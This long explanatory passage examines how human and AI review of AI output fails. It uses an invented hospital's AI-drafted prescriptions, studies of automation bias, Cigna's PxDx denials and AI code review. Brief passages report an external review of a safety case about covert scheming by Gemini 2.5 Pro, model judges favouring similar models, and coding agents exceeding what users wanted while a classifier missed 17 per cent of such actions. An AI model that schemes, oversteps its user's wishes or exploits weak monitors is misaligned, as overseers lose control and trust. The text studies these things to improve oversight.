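A hospital might add a second AI model to check the first one's drafts. Software doesn't get bored or defer to a senior colleague, but two models can make the same mistakes because they may have learned from much the same text or may read the same faulty record.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between larger and more accurate models, even when these came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable,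 and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Buying the checker from a different supplier is therefore sensible but may not be enough. These studies used test questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so a hospital can't learn from them how often its own checker will miss a wrong dose.

Suppose the second model would miss 30 per cent of the 200 dose errors and interactions if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, and 65 per cent if they were highly dependent on them. That would leave the staff 60 errors to catch with unrelated mistakes and 130 with highly dependent ones. The doctor, pharmacist and nurse, checking independently, together let through 7 per cent of the errors that reach them. About 4 errors a year would therefore get past everyone if the models' mistakes were unrelated and 9 if they were highly dependent, compared with 14 without the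 AI checker. Even a highly dependent checker is useful if the staff don't change how they work.

Pharmacists might miss more errors, though, if the screen says "AI-checked". If the pharmacist's miss probability rose from 0.2 to 0.31, adding the highly dependent checker would no longer reduce the number of harmed patients.

The second model would do nothing about the 20 restarted drugs, since it works from the same incomplete record.

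A hospital can at least avoid making the checks more dependent on each other by design. If the checker receives the first model's draft and explanation, it may accept a plausible argument for a wrong dose. It could instead produce its own list from the original records, and ordinary software could flag the differences for a person. Cymek's experiments did not test this on AI, but it is a reasonable extension of their blinded inspections.

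### Finding dependence in a workflow

SPAR-H is a simpler method that builds on THERP. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) attribute dependence between larger tasks to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next. They tell analysts to consider whether the same people do both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether any new information arrives in between.

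New information does the most to reduce dependence between actions. In one of Whaley and Kelly's examples, operators at a shut-down reactor fail to recognise that it is losing coolant. Later the coolant level falls so far that the pumps begin to malfunction and alarms sound. The alarms would force the operators to reconsider, so Whaley and Kelly set the dependence of the next action at zero. A different crew or a long delay may help, but neither guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief. In NRC's newer model, from 2021, analysts similarly consider how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

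For each pair of checks, the analyst can ask what the later reviewer will see that could reveal the earlier reviewer's mistake. If the later reviewer will see only the draft and a signature, it is safer to assume considerable dependence between the two checks. The table applies this question to the hospital.

| What the checks share | How to find it | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A screen | Open a case as each reviewer and note what appears first | Show the pharmacist the record first, and the doctor's signature last |
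| A source | Trace each important fact to the person or system that entered it | Give the pharmacist the laboratory's result, not the AI's summary of it |
| A missing fact | Ask staff which decisions they don't write down | Have the doctor mark each stopped drug in the record |
| A time and place | Watch whether two people check together | Have the second person check later and elsewhere |
| An incentive | Ask who loses if a reviewer rejects the output | Use a reviewer whose manager has no stake in the tool |

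*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) recommends much the same separation of time, distance and information sources, based partly on a safety review for a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks there had become a superficial routine, and as a result operators took other safety-critical checks less seriously, particularly the independent ones. A weak check can therefore weaken others elsewhere in the organisation, even ones that never handle the same case.

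An AI developer that writes its own safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, has an interest in the conclusion, and reviewers who work for the same company may share that interest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Each read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them. They found problems that affected how far anyone could rely on the case, including that it never defined "severe harm". There was no comparison group of insiders, so we can't tell how much the reviewers' independence contributed to these findings.

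Separating checks has drawbacks. The pharmacist may need the doctor's reasons to judge an unusual dose, so it makes more sense to reveal them after the pharmacist has recorded a first opinion than to hide them permanently. Cymek's pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone, and in a hospital each false alarm could delay a patient's medicine.

Double checks also take time. Those in the children's hospital averaged 6.4 minutes each. At that rate, an extra independent check on all 10,000 discharge prescriptions would take nearly 1,070 hours a year. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent double checks only in higher-risk situations. If the hospital limited them to prescriptions with drugs such as insulin or blood thinners, and these were a tenth of the total, the checks would take about 107 hours a year.

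## How a review fails while appearing to be done

Making two checks independent helps only if both reviewers actually check. The hospital's software records a doctor's signature on every discharge prescription, which looks the same whether she spent four minutes on the draft or four seconds. To find out how a signed review could have failed, an analyst can go through a standard list of ways to fail at a task, then look for the conditions that make each failure likely.

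### Ways a check can fail

The Energy Institute gives analysts about 30 guidewords, short prompts for thinking about what could go wrong at each step. Five concern checking, and the examples in the table apply those five to AI review.

| Guideword | Example in AI review |
|---|---|
| Check omitted | A doctor signs an AI-drafted prescription without looking at the patient's record. |
| Check incomplete | She compares the drugs with the record but not the doses. |
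| Right check on wrong object | A programmer tests an agent's code thoroughly, but runs the tests on yesterday's version. |
| Wrong check on right object | A lawyer confirms that the cases in an AI-drafted brief exist, but not that they support the argument. |
| Check too early or too late | A manager approves an agent's plan, and the agent then changes the plan. |

All five can end in an approval that looks normal in the log. The programmer and the lawyer may have worked hard, so even a record of the time they spent would not reveal the failure.

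Four more guidewords concern retrieving information. A reviewer may not obtain it, may obtain the wrong information or only part of it, or may misinterpret it. For example, a doctor checking a dose that depends on how well the patient's kidneys work might never open the kidney results, or might open last year's by mistake. She might see today's result without the earlier ones that show a steep decline. Or she might take the lack of a warning on the screen to mean that the software has checked the dose.

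A separate guideword covers violations, such as knowingly signing the last ten drafts of a shift unread.

Applying every guideword to every part of a task usually takes too much effort, so analysts choose a subset. Some organisations use the full list when a process is new to them, as AI review often is. For the doctor's comparison, the ten guidewords described here are a reasonable start, since most of the others concern physical actions.

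In a group session, the analyst can apply the guidewords at each step, or introduce them at the start and let people describe how the job goes wrong. The Energy Institute finds that the second approach suits people who do the job. It also recommends inviting some less experienced staff, because a group of experts may share assumptions and habits that none of them questions.

### Following wrong advice

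Guidewords don't explain why a trained person would approve a wrong answer. One cause is automation bias, which psychologists first studied in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half with the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

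The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it monitored better. Those with it tended to miss events it didn't announce and to follow its advice when it was wrong. *Automation*, a related report, found that such an aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error.

Experiments with AI advice have found large effects too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,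 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

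Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over six cases, three of which had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. Sánchez notes that the trial doesn't show the course was useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

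Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the doctor's task. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it. According to Epocrates, they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians didn't deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75 per cent considered the drafts safe.

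The invented doctor's miss probability of 0.7 is therefore plausible. The gap between the two results also suggests that some physicians edited a draft and still left the error in, so a hospital can't treat an edit as proof that the doctor checked the medical content.

Reading the evidence doesn't always help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI answer and could then change their own answers. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

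In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong, so following the AI would have introduced an error. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. The researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so the questions that had them may simply have been harder.

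Relying on the sources was usually sensible. The AI's answer was right for 92.9 per cent of questions when at least one source supported it, compared with 65.8 per cent when none did. The habit fails when a source supports the AI's statement in general but the statement is wrong for the particular patient. For example, a prescribing guideline may support the usual dose of a blood thinner, but it won't include the fact that this patient's doctor stopped the drug after a bleed.

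Some reviewers have doubts and approve anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

Reviewers can also reject too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, which is about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical might make them reject more of both.

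### Studies that found smaller effects

In other studies, wrong advice rarely did harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.6 per cent). In 12 of these, the pathologist had clearly adopted a wrong answer from the AI.

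However, the AI was wrong only 120 times, so the 12 cases are 10 per cent of the observations in which it was wrong, though only 0.2 per cent of all observations. The 0.2 per cent describes the risk to an average patient, but the 10 per cent is a better measure of the pathologist as a safeguard. That rate is much better than the results for the mammograms, but it is not negligible.

The same distinction applies to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with AI help. The AI misled teams in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right, but those cases can include many where the AI was right too. Agreement was more dangerous, because when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to accept correct help 64.5 per cent of the time.

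*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when one side doesn't respond to a claim. They followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. In a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

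Experience explains part of the variation. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Incorrect advice often reduced diagnostic performance, but less so among experts and more self-confident people. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

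How easily the reviewer can check the advice probably matters too. A pathologist has the tissue on the screen and can look again at the relevant part. Sánchez suggests that AI advice may be harder to judge when checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results so far. If it is right, the doctor's check is probably weakest for restarted drugs, because nothing on her screen contradicts the draft.

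### Missing what the software doesn't flag

Automation complacency is harder to observe, because a reviewer who looks less carefully may spend just as long at the screen. In an eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI.

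In that study, the AI left the cancer unmarked but gave no wrong advice, and the readers were less likely to find the cancer themselves. The hospital's interaction warnings could have the same effect if a contractor leaves them muted. Doctors may then look less carefully for interactions than if the software had never had warnings.

The eye-tracking study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. The much larger Swedish MASAI trial, which tested screening in practice, gives some reassurance. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the usual way or with AI support. If AI had made readers miss many more cancers, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This doesn't rule out complacency about individual scans, but it suggests that any complacency did not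 make the programme as a whole less effective.

Falling attention affects some review steps more than others. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch for signals that appear briefly, so a moment's inattention can make them miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays until the expert moves on. Reading a drafted prescription is like screening, because a distracted doctor can start again. Watching an agent work in real time is more like the vigilance task, because the agent may delete a file before the person's attention returns.

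### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an artificial baggage-screening task in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. The share of targets that people missed rose fourfold.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. About 1 per cent of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

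The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that frequency didn't change how well radiologists could tell cancer from healthy tissue. The two results are compatible, because when cancer is rare, a radiologist may see the same faint mark but demand stronger evidence before reporting it. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, which fits this explanation, although the difference could be due to chance.

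Serious errors in drafts are also rare. Each of the hospital's 20 doctors signs about 500 drafts a year, of which about 11 contain a serious error. A doctor may go a month without seeing one, and each sound draft gives her more reason to expect the next to be sound.

When errors are rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them but fewer in total, so a more accurate AI is not worse for patients. In a thousand mammograms, radiologists would miss 60 of 500 cancers at the laboratory's rate of cancer and 3 of 10 at the clinic's. But it would be a mistake to assume that a doctor who catches 90 per cent of a poor model's errors will also catch 90 per cent of a good one's.

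Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that in earlier experiments correct computer cues helped people find rare targets, while incorrect cues made the targets harder to find. In her own experiments, people missed fewer targets when they searched the image before seeing the cues. The order in which a screen presents the same information can therefore affect what a reviewer finds.

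### Too much to review

A reviewer may know how to check an output but have no time to do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent keeps asking for permission to continue and its user stops paying close attention to the requests. The user would also have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans and tool use, which appear faster than anyone can read them.

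People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save effort and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Mitchell and colleagues argue their position from other people's research and did not measure how many errors people miss because of approval fatigue.

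An approval log can look complete even when the reviewer had too little time to review carefully. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day, and judging one properly takes two minutes. Judging them all would take six hours and 40 minutes. A programmer with one hour to spare could give each request 18 seconds, or judge 30 properly and approve the other 170 without checking them, and her log would show 200 approvals in both cases.

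The invented hospital produces about 27 discharge prescriptions a day. If a careful comparison takes five minutes, the doctors together need two and a quarter hours a day. If their schedule leaves 45 minutes, they can read one draft in three, as the doctor in the example does. Reminding her to be careful would not make up the 90-minute shortfall.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who reviews draft prescriptions all day no longer gets much practice at writing them. If she slowly forgets how to work out a dose, she will also be worse at noticing a wrong one. The evidence on this conflicts, and most of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen.

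In a study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of these 1,443 procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The patients or other conditions may have changed between the two periods, so AI may not have caused the fall.

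Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. That final figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

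The Norwegian study is evidence against a large loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a drop of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. It counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have depended on it. The Norwegians had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures while it was in routine use at their centres.

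Training with AI might even improve skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with it did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

All three studies measured how well doctors work without AI, but not how well they catch the AI's mistakes, which is the skill a reviewer needs. The argument from colonoscopy to prescribing therefore depends on the assumption that the two skills decline together.

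### From test cases to daily work

These experiments do not directly give a miss probability for the hospital's doctor, because errors were far too common in them. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22 per cent of the drafts, Dratsch and colleagues in 30 per cent of the mammograms after the first ten, and Qazi and colleagues in half of one group's recommendations. Only 2.2 per cent of the hospital's drafts contain a serious error.

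It isn't obvious which way this distorts the results. Someone who has met three wrong answers in an afternoon may become suspicious and catch more errors than she would at work. But she may take less care, because no patient suffers when she misses an error in a test. She has also had only an hour or two to learn the tool's weaknesses, whereas a doctor who has used it for a year might know that it often gets children's doses wrong.

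Volunteers also know they are in an experiment. Giving a doctor 75 minutes for six cases removes the interruptions and waiting patients that make a real review hard. Such experiments can test whether people recognise a wrong answer when they study it, but not how often people at work study it. Slipping test cases into normal work, as Evans and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring that.

The AI models have also changed. The Pakistani physicians consulted ChatGPT-4o, which is old by late-2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why people fail than of how often they will fail with a current tool.

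### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Human factors engineers sort failures into four types by what the person intended. The examples in the table come from the doctor's review of a draft.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person means to do the right thing but does something else | She means to approve one prescription and clicks "approve all" |
| Lapse | The person forgets something | A phone call interrupts her at the sixth medicine, and she starts again at the eighth |
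| Mistake | The person does what she meant to do, but her judgement is wrong | She accepts a wrong dose because the AI's reason for it sounds plausible |
| Violation | The person knowingly departs from a rule | She signs a draft unread to clear the queue |

Any of the four could lead to the same wrong prescription with the same signature on it. The Energy Institute separates them because different measures prevent them. Training can reduce mistakes and violations but has little effect on slips and lapses, since people who click the wrong button already know which one is right. Reducing distractions helps with slips and lapses but is less likely to stop violations.

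Automation bias leads mostly to mistakes, because the reviewer believes the answer is right. Time pressure can cause all four types and is often the reason for a violation. A manager who then blames laziness will choose the wrong remedy. The Energy Institute warns that task analysis alone can't control the risk where people often break the rules. The analysis can show why they break them, for instance because a procedure is too difficult or leaves too little time, but the organisation may also need a specialist to review its safety culture.

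Of the 220 serious errors a year in the example, the doctors let through about 147 in drafts they approve unread and about 7 in drafts they read. About 95 per cent of the errors they miss are in drafts that nobody read. A course on recognising AI errors might help the doctors catch some of the 7, but it would not reduce the 147 unless it also persuaded them to read more drafts and they had time to do so.

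### How vulnerable is the doctor's signature?

An analyst can check any review step for the performance influencing factors behind these failures. Support for these factors ranges from experiments to reasoning alone.

| Factor | Support | At the doctor's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer appears before the reviewer forms her own | Laboratory experiments | The screen opens with a complete draft |
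| Serious errors are rare | Laboratory experiments and a study in a clinic | Each doctor meets about one a month, and one restarted drug a year |
| A wrong answer looks well supported | One experiment, without random assignment | A restarted drug looks like one of the patient's regular medicines |
| Approving is much quicker than checking | Reasoning and users' accounts | Signing takes seconds and comparing takes minutes |
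| Other tasks compete for attention | Experiments on monitoring and inspection | The ward interrupts her |
| Somebody else checks afterwards | Experiments, with mixed results | A pharmacist and a nurse follow her |
| The reviewer seldom learns what she missed | Reasoning | An error may come to light only after the patient has gone home |
| The reviewer rarely does the task unaided | Conflicting studies of colonoscopy | The AI writes all the first drafts |

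All eight factors are present, which is a strong reason to study this step closely. But the count doesn't give the probability that a doctor will miss something, because some of the factors overlap and nobody has worked out how much each one adds to it.

The factors affect the doctor's comparison more than the signature, because the software holds back a prescription until the doctor signs it, but doesn't hold it back if the doctor hasn't read it. Anything that makes signing fast also makes the comparison easier to skip.

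The doctor may remember stopping the restarted drugs, which gives her one advantage over the volunteers in the experiments, who had to judge advice about cases they had never seen. But she has to recall this at the right moment, perhaps days later and after many other patients, while reading a tidy list that includes them.

The most uncertain figure in the example is the doctor's miss rate when she reads a draft. The calculation assumes one error in ten, but the experiments give reason to doubt that. If she missed four in ten, her overall miss probability would be 0.8 instead of 0.7, and 32 serious errors a year would reach patients instead of 28. That difference is small enough to go unnoticed. Her miss rate would matter more if the hospital gave her time to read every draft, because 16 errors a year would still reach patients instead of the expected 4.

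## Measuring whether a review step works in live use

The hospital can't take its doctors' miss probability from other people's experiments, so it has to measure it on the wards. The prescribing software already records who signed each draft, when they signed it and whether they changed anything. A manager would probably look first at the approval rate in these records.

### What an approval rate can hide

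Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1 per cent of them are wrong. The table compares three people who might review them.

| Reviewer | Outputs rejected | Wrong outputs caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the wrong outputs and nothing else | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| Rejects every hundredth output without reading any | 100 | About 1 | 99% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |

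The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is perfect and the other does no checking. The third reviewer's rate is slightly higher, but a manager could take her 100 per cent as a sign that the AI is excellent. The manager can't interpret any of these rates without knowing which outputs were wrong, and the approval log doesn't show that.

Developers of coding agents have the same difficulty. Anthropic's agent Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of these requests and described the problem as approval fatigue. Fatigue could explain that rate, but so could careful users reviewing an agent that seldom proposes anything harmful. If 1 per cent of the requests were harmful, users who rejected 7 per cent could have stopped all of the harmful ones or none.

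Anthropic also tested an automated replacement, a classifier that decides which actions can go ahead without asking the user. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Unlike the 93 per cent, this is a miss probability, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Comparing the classifier with people would require mixing the same 52 actions into ordinary requests and counting how many of them users stop.

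The share of outputs that reviewers change has much the same weakness. Serious errors occur in 2.2 per cent of the hospital's drafts, but a doctor who changes 2.2 per cent of them may only be tidying the wording. Comparing doctors with each other is more useful. If 19 doctors each change about a tenth of their drafts and the twentieth changes none of her 500, chance can't explain the difference. Her patients' cases may be unusually simple, but the hospital has good reason to ask why she made no changes.

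### Time per review, and Cigna's denials

Review time is most informative when it is very short, because nobody can compare ten medicines with a patient's record in four seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence, since the doctor may have left the draft open while she answered the phone.

Average review times can also mislead. If a doctor spends five minutes on one draft in three and signs the others in five seconds, her average is about 100 seconds, which seems hurried but plausible. The hospital should look at the spread of times, which would show that she signs two-thirds of the drafts in five seconds.

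The best-known case of very short reviews comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts the treatment. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

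At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. If the documents are accurate, the doctors cannot have examined the cases individually, so they signed for reviews they had not done.

That doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. A fixed list may give the right answer for most claims, and the former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews come after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care.

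Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. The court had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and on that basis it reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. It allowed three of the six plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Cigna had broken its duties to plan members by using PxDx, and two of those three to pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. It dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves but let the plaintiffs amend them.

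A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, and that the other three plaintiffs had received none. They had no evidence to rebut this, so they couldn't challenge the use of PxDx. An organisation that wants to know how well a review step works therefore needs to record which cases went through it and how long each one took.

In its formal answer in May 2025, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). No court had yet decided what Cigna's doctors did.

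### Errors that come to light later

An organisation can also count the errors found in outputs that a reviewer had approved. Each one is a definite failure of the review. But an error is counted only if somebody notices it, reports it and traces it back to the review, so the count may miss most errors.

Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. If that rate held for wrong denials, 1,000 of them would lead to 50 appeals, some of which would fail. One patient in ProPublica's report, a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal, saying the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, so a count that stopped at the first appeal would have recorded the denial as correct.

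The hospital would have too few reports to tell whether the doctors' checks were working. If staff hear about one in ten of the serious errors that reach patients, they hear of about three of the 28 that now get through each year. If the doctors stopped checking altogether, 40 would get through and staff would hear of about four. Nobody could tell those two situations apart, because the number of reports varies by more than that from year to year. A single report is still worth investigating, since it may reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought of.

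Software companies have far more cases to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer reached roughly double in the tenth month after the announcement.

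Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

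The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes, a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, not that the missing human reviews had never been worth much. They point out that reverts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. A rise in pull requests can also lower the share that are reverts. The share of pull requests that people merge is an even worse measure, because a more lenient reviewer keeps it high.

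The company also replaced human review with AI review, so its experience doesn't show what happens when code gets no review at all. The number of pull requests with no human review grew much faster than their share of the total. If the volume and coverage figures start from the same period, that number rose about ninefold, from 11 per cent of the old volume to 32 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large. A rare but disastrous fault among them would hardly affect the revert rate.

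An approval without comment is as ambiguous as the doctor's signature. The reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. Some evidence suggests that people still took the AI-written code seriously when they did review it. It received about 9 per cent more human comments than the same developers' other work and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. The company could learn more by having someone properly review a random sample of the code approved without comment.

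### Reviewing a sample again

In a blind re-review, a second person checks a random sample of outputs without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This finds errors that nobody has reported. It also lets an organisation estimate the first reviewer's miss probability, provided it samples at the right point in the workflow.

The hospital's existing audit samples prescriptions too late to measure how well the doctors check them. The medication safety pharmacist examines 600 prescriptions a year, but three people have already checked each one, and only about one of the 600 will contain a serious error that the records could reveal. The audit may still pick up a new fault in the tool.

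Suppose the hospital samples 2,500 drafts as the AI wrote them and gives them to a pharmacist who hasn't seen the doctors' changes. About 50 contain a serious dose error or interaction. The doctors miss 70 per cent of these errors, so they have caught 15. The pharmacist misses 20 per cent and finds 40. If their misses are unrelated, 12 errors will be caught by both. The doctors therefore caught 12 of the 40 errors that the pharmacist found, or 30 per cent, which matches the share they caught of all 50.

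The hospital can also estimate how many errors both of them missed. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated 15 × 40 / 12 = 50 errors. Together they found 43, so they missed about seven. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

This calculation assumes that the doctors and the pharmacist catch errors independently. If they overlook the same obscure interactions, those interactions appear on neither list, and the doctors seem better than they are. The five or so restarted drugs in the sample don't appear on the pharmacist's list either. The method also takes a lot of time, since the pharmacist would need about 208 hours to re-review 2,500 drafts at five minutes each.

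### Planting known errors

Airports avoid this expense by creating the errors themselves. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who flags it gets a message saying it was a test. The supervisor knows how many threats were planted, so the miss probability is the number missed divided by that total. The radiologists who read planted mammograms in their normal workload took a similar test.

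The number of seeded errors the hospital needs depends on which miss rates it wants to distinguish. Suppose it wants to know whether its doctors miss one error in ten, the rate it requires, or three in ten. It seeds some errors and sets how many the doctors may miss and still pass. The figures below come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of misses.

| Errors planted | Most they may miss and still pass | Chance of failing if they miss 1 in 10 | Chance of passing if they miss 3 in 10 |
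|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 3 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 7 | 4% | 6% |
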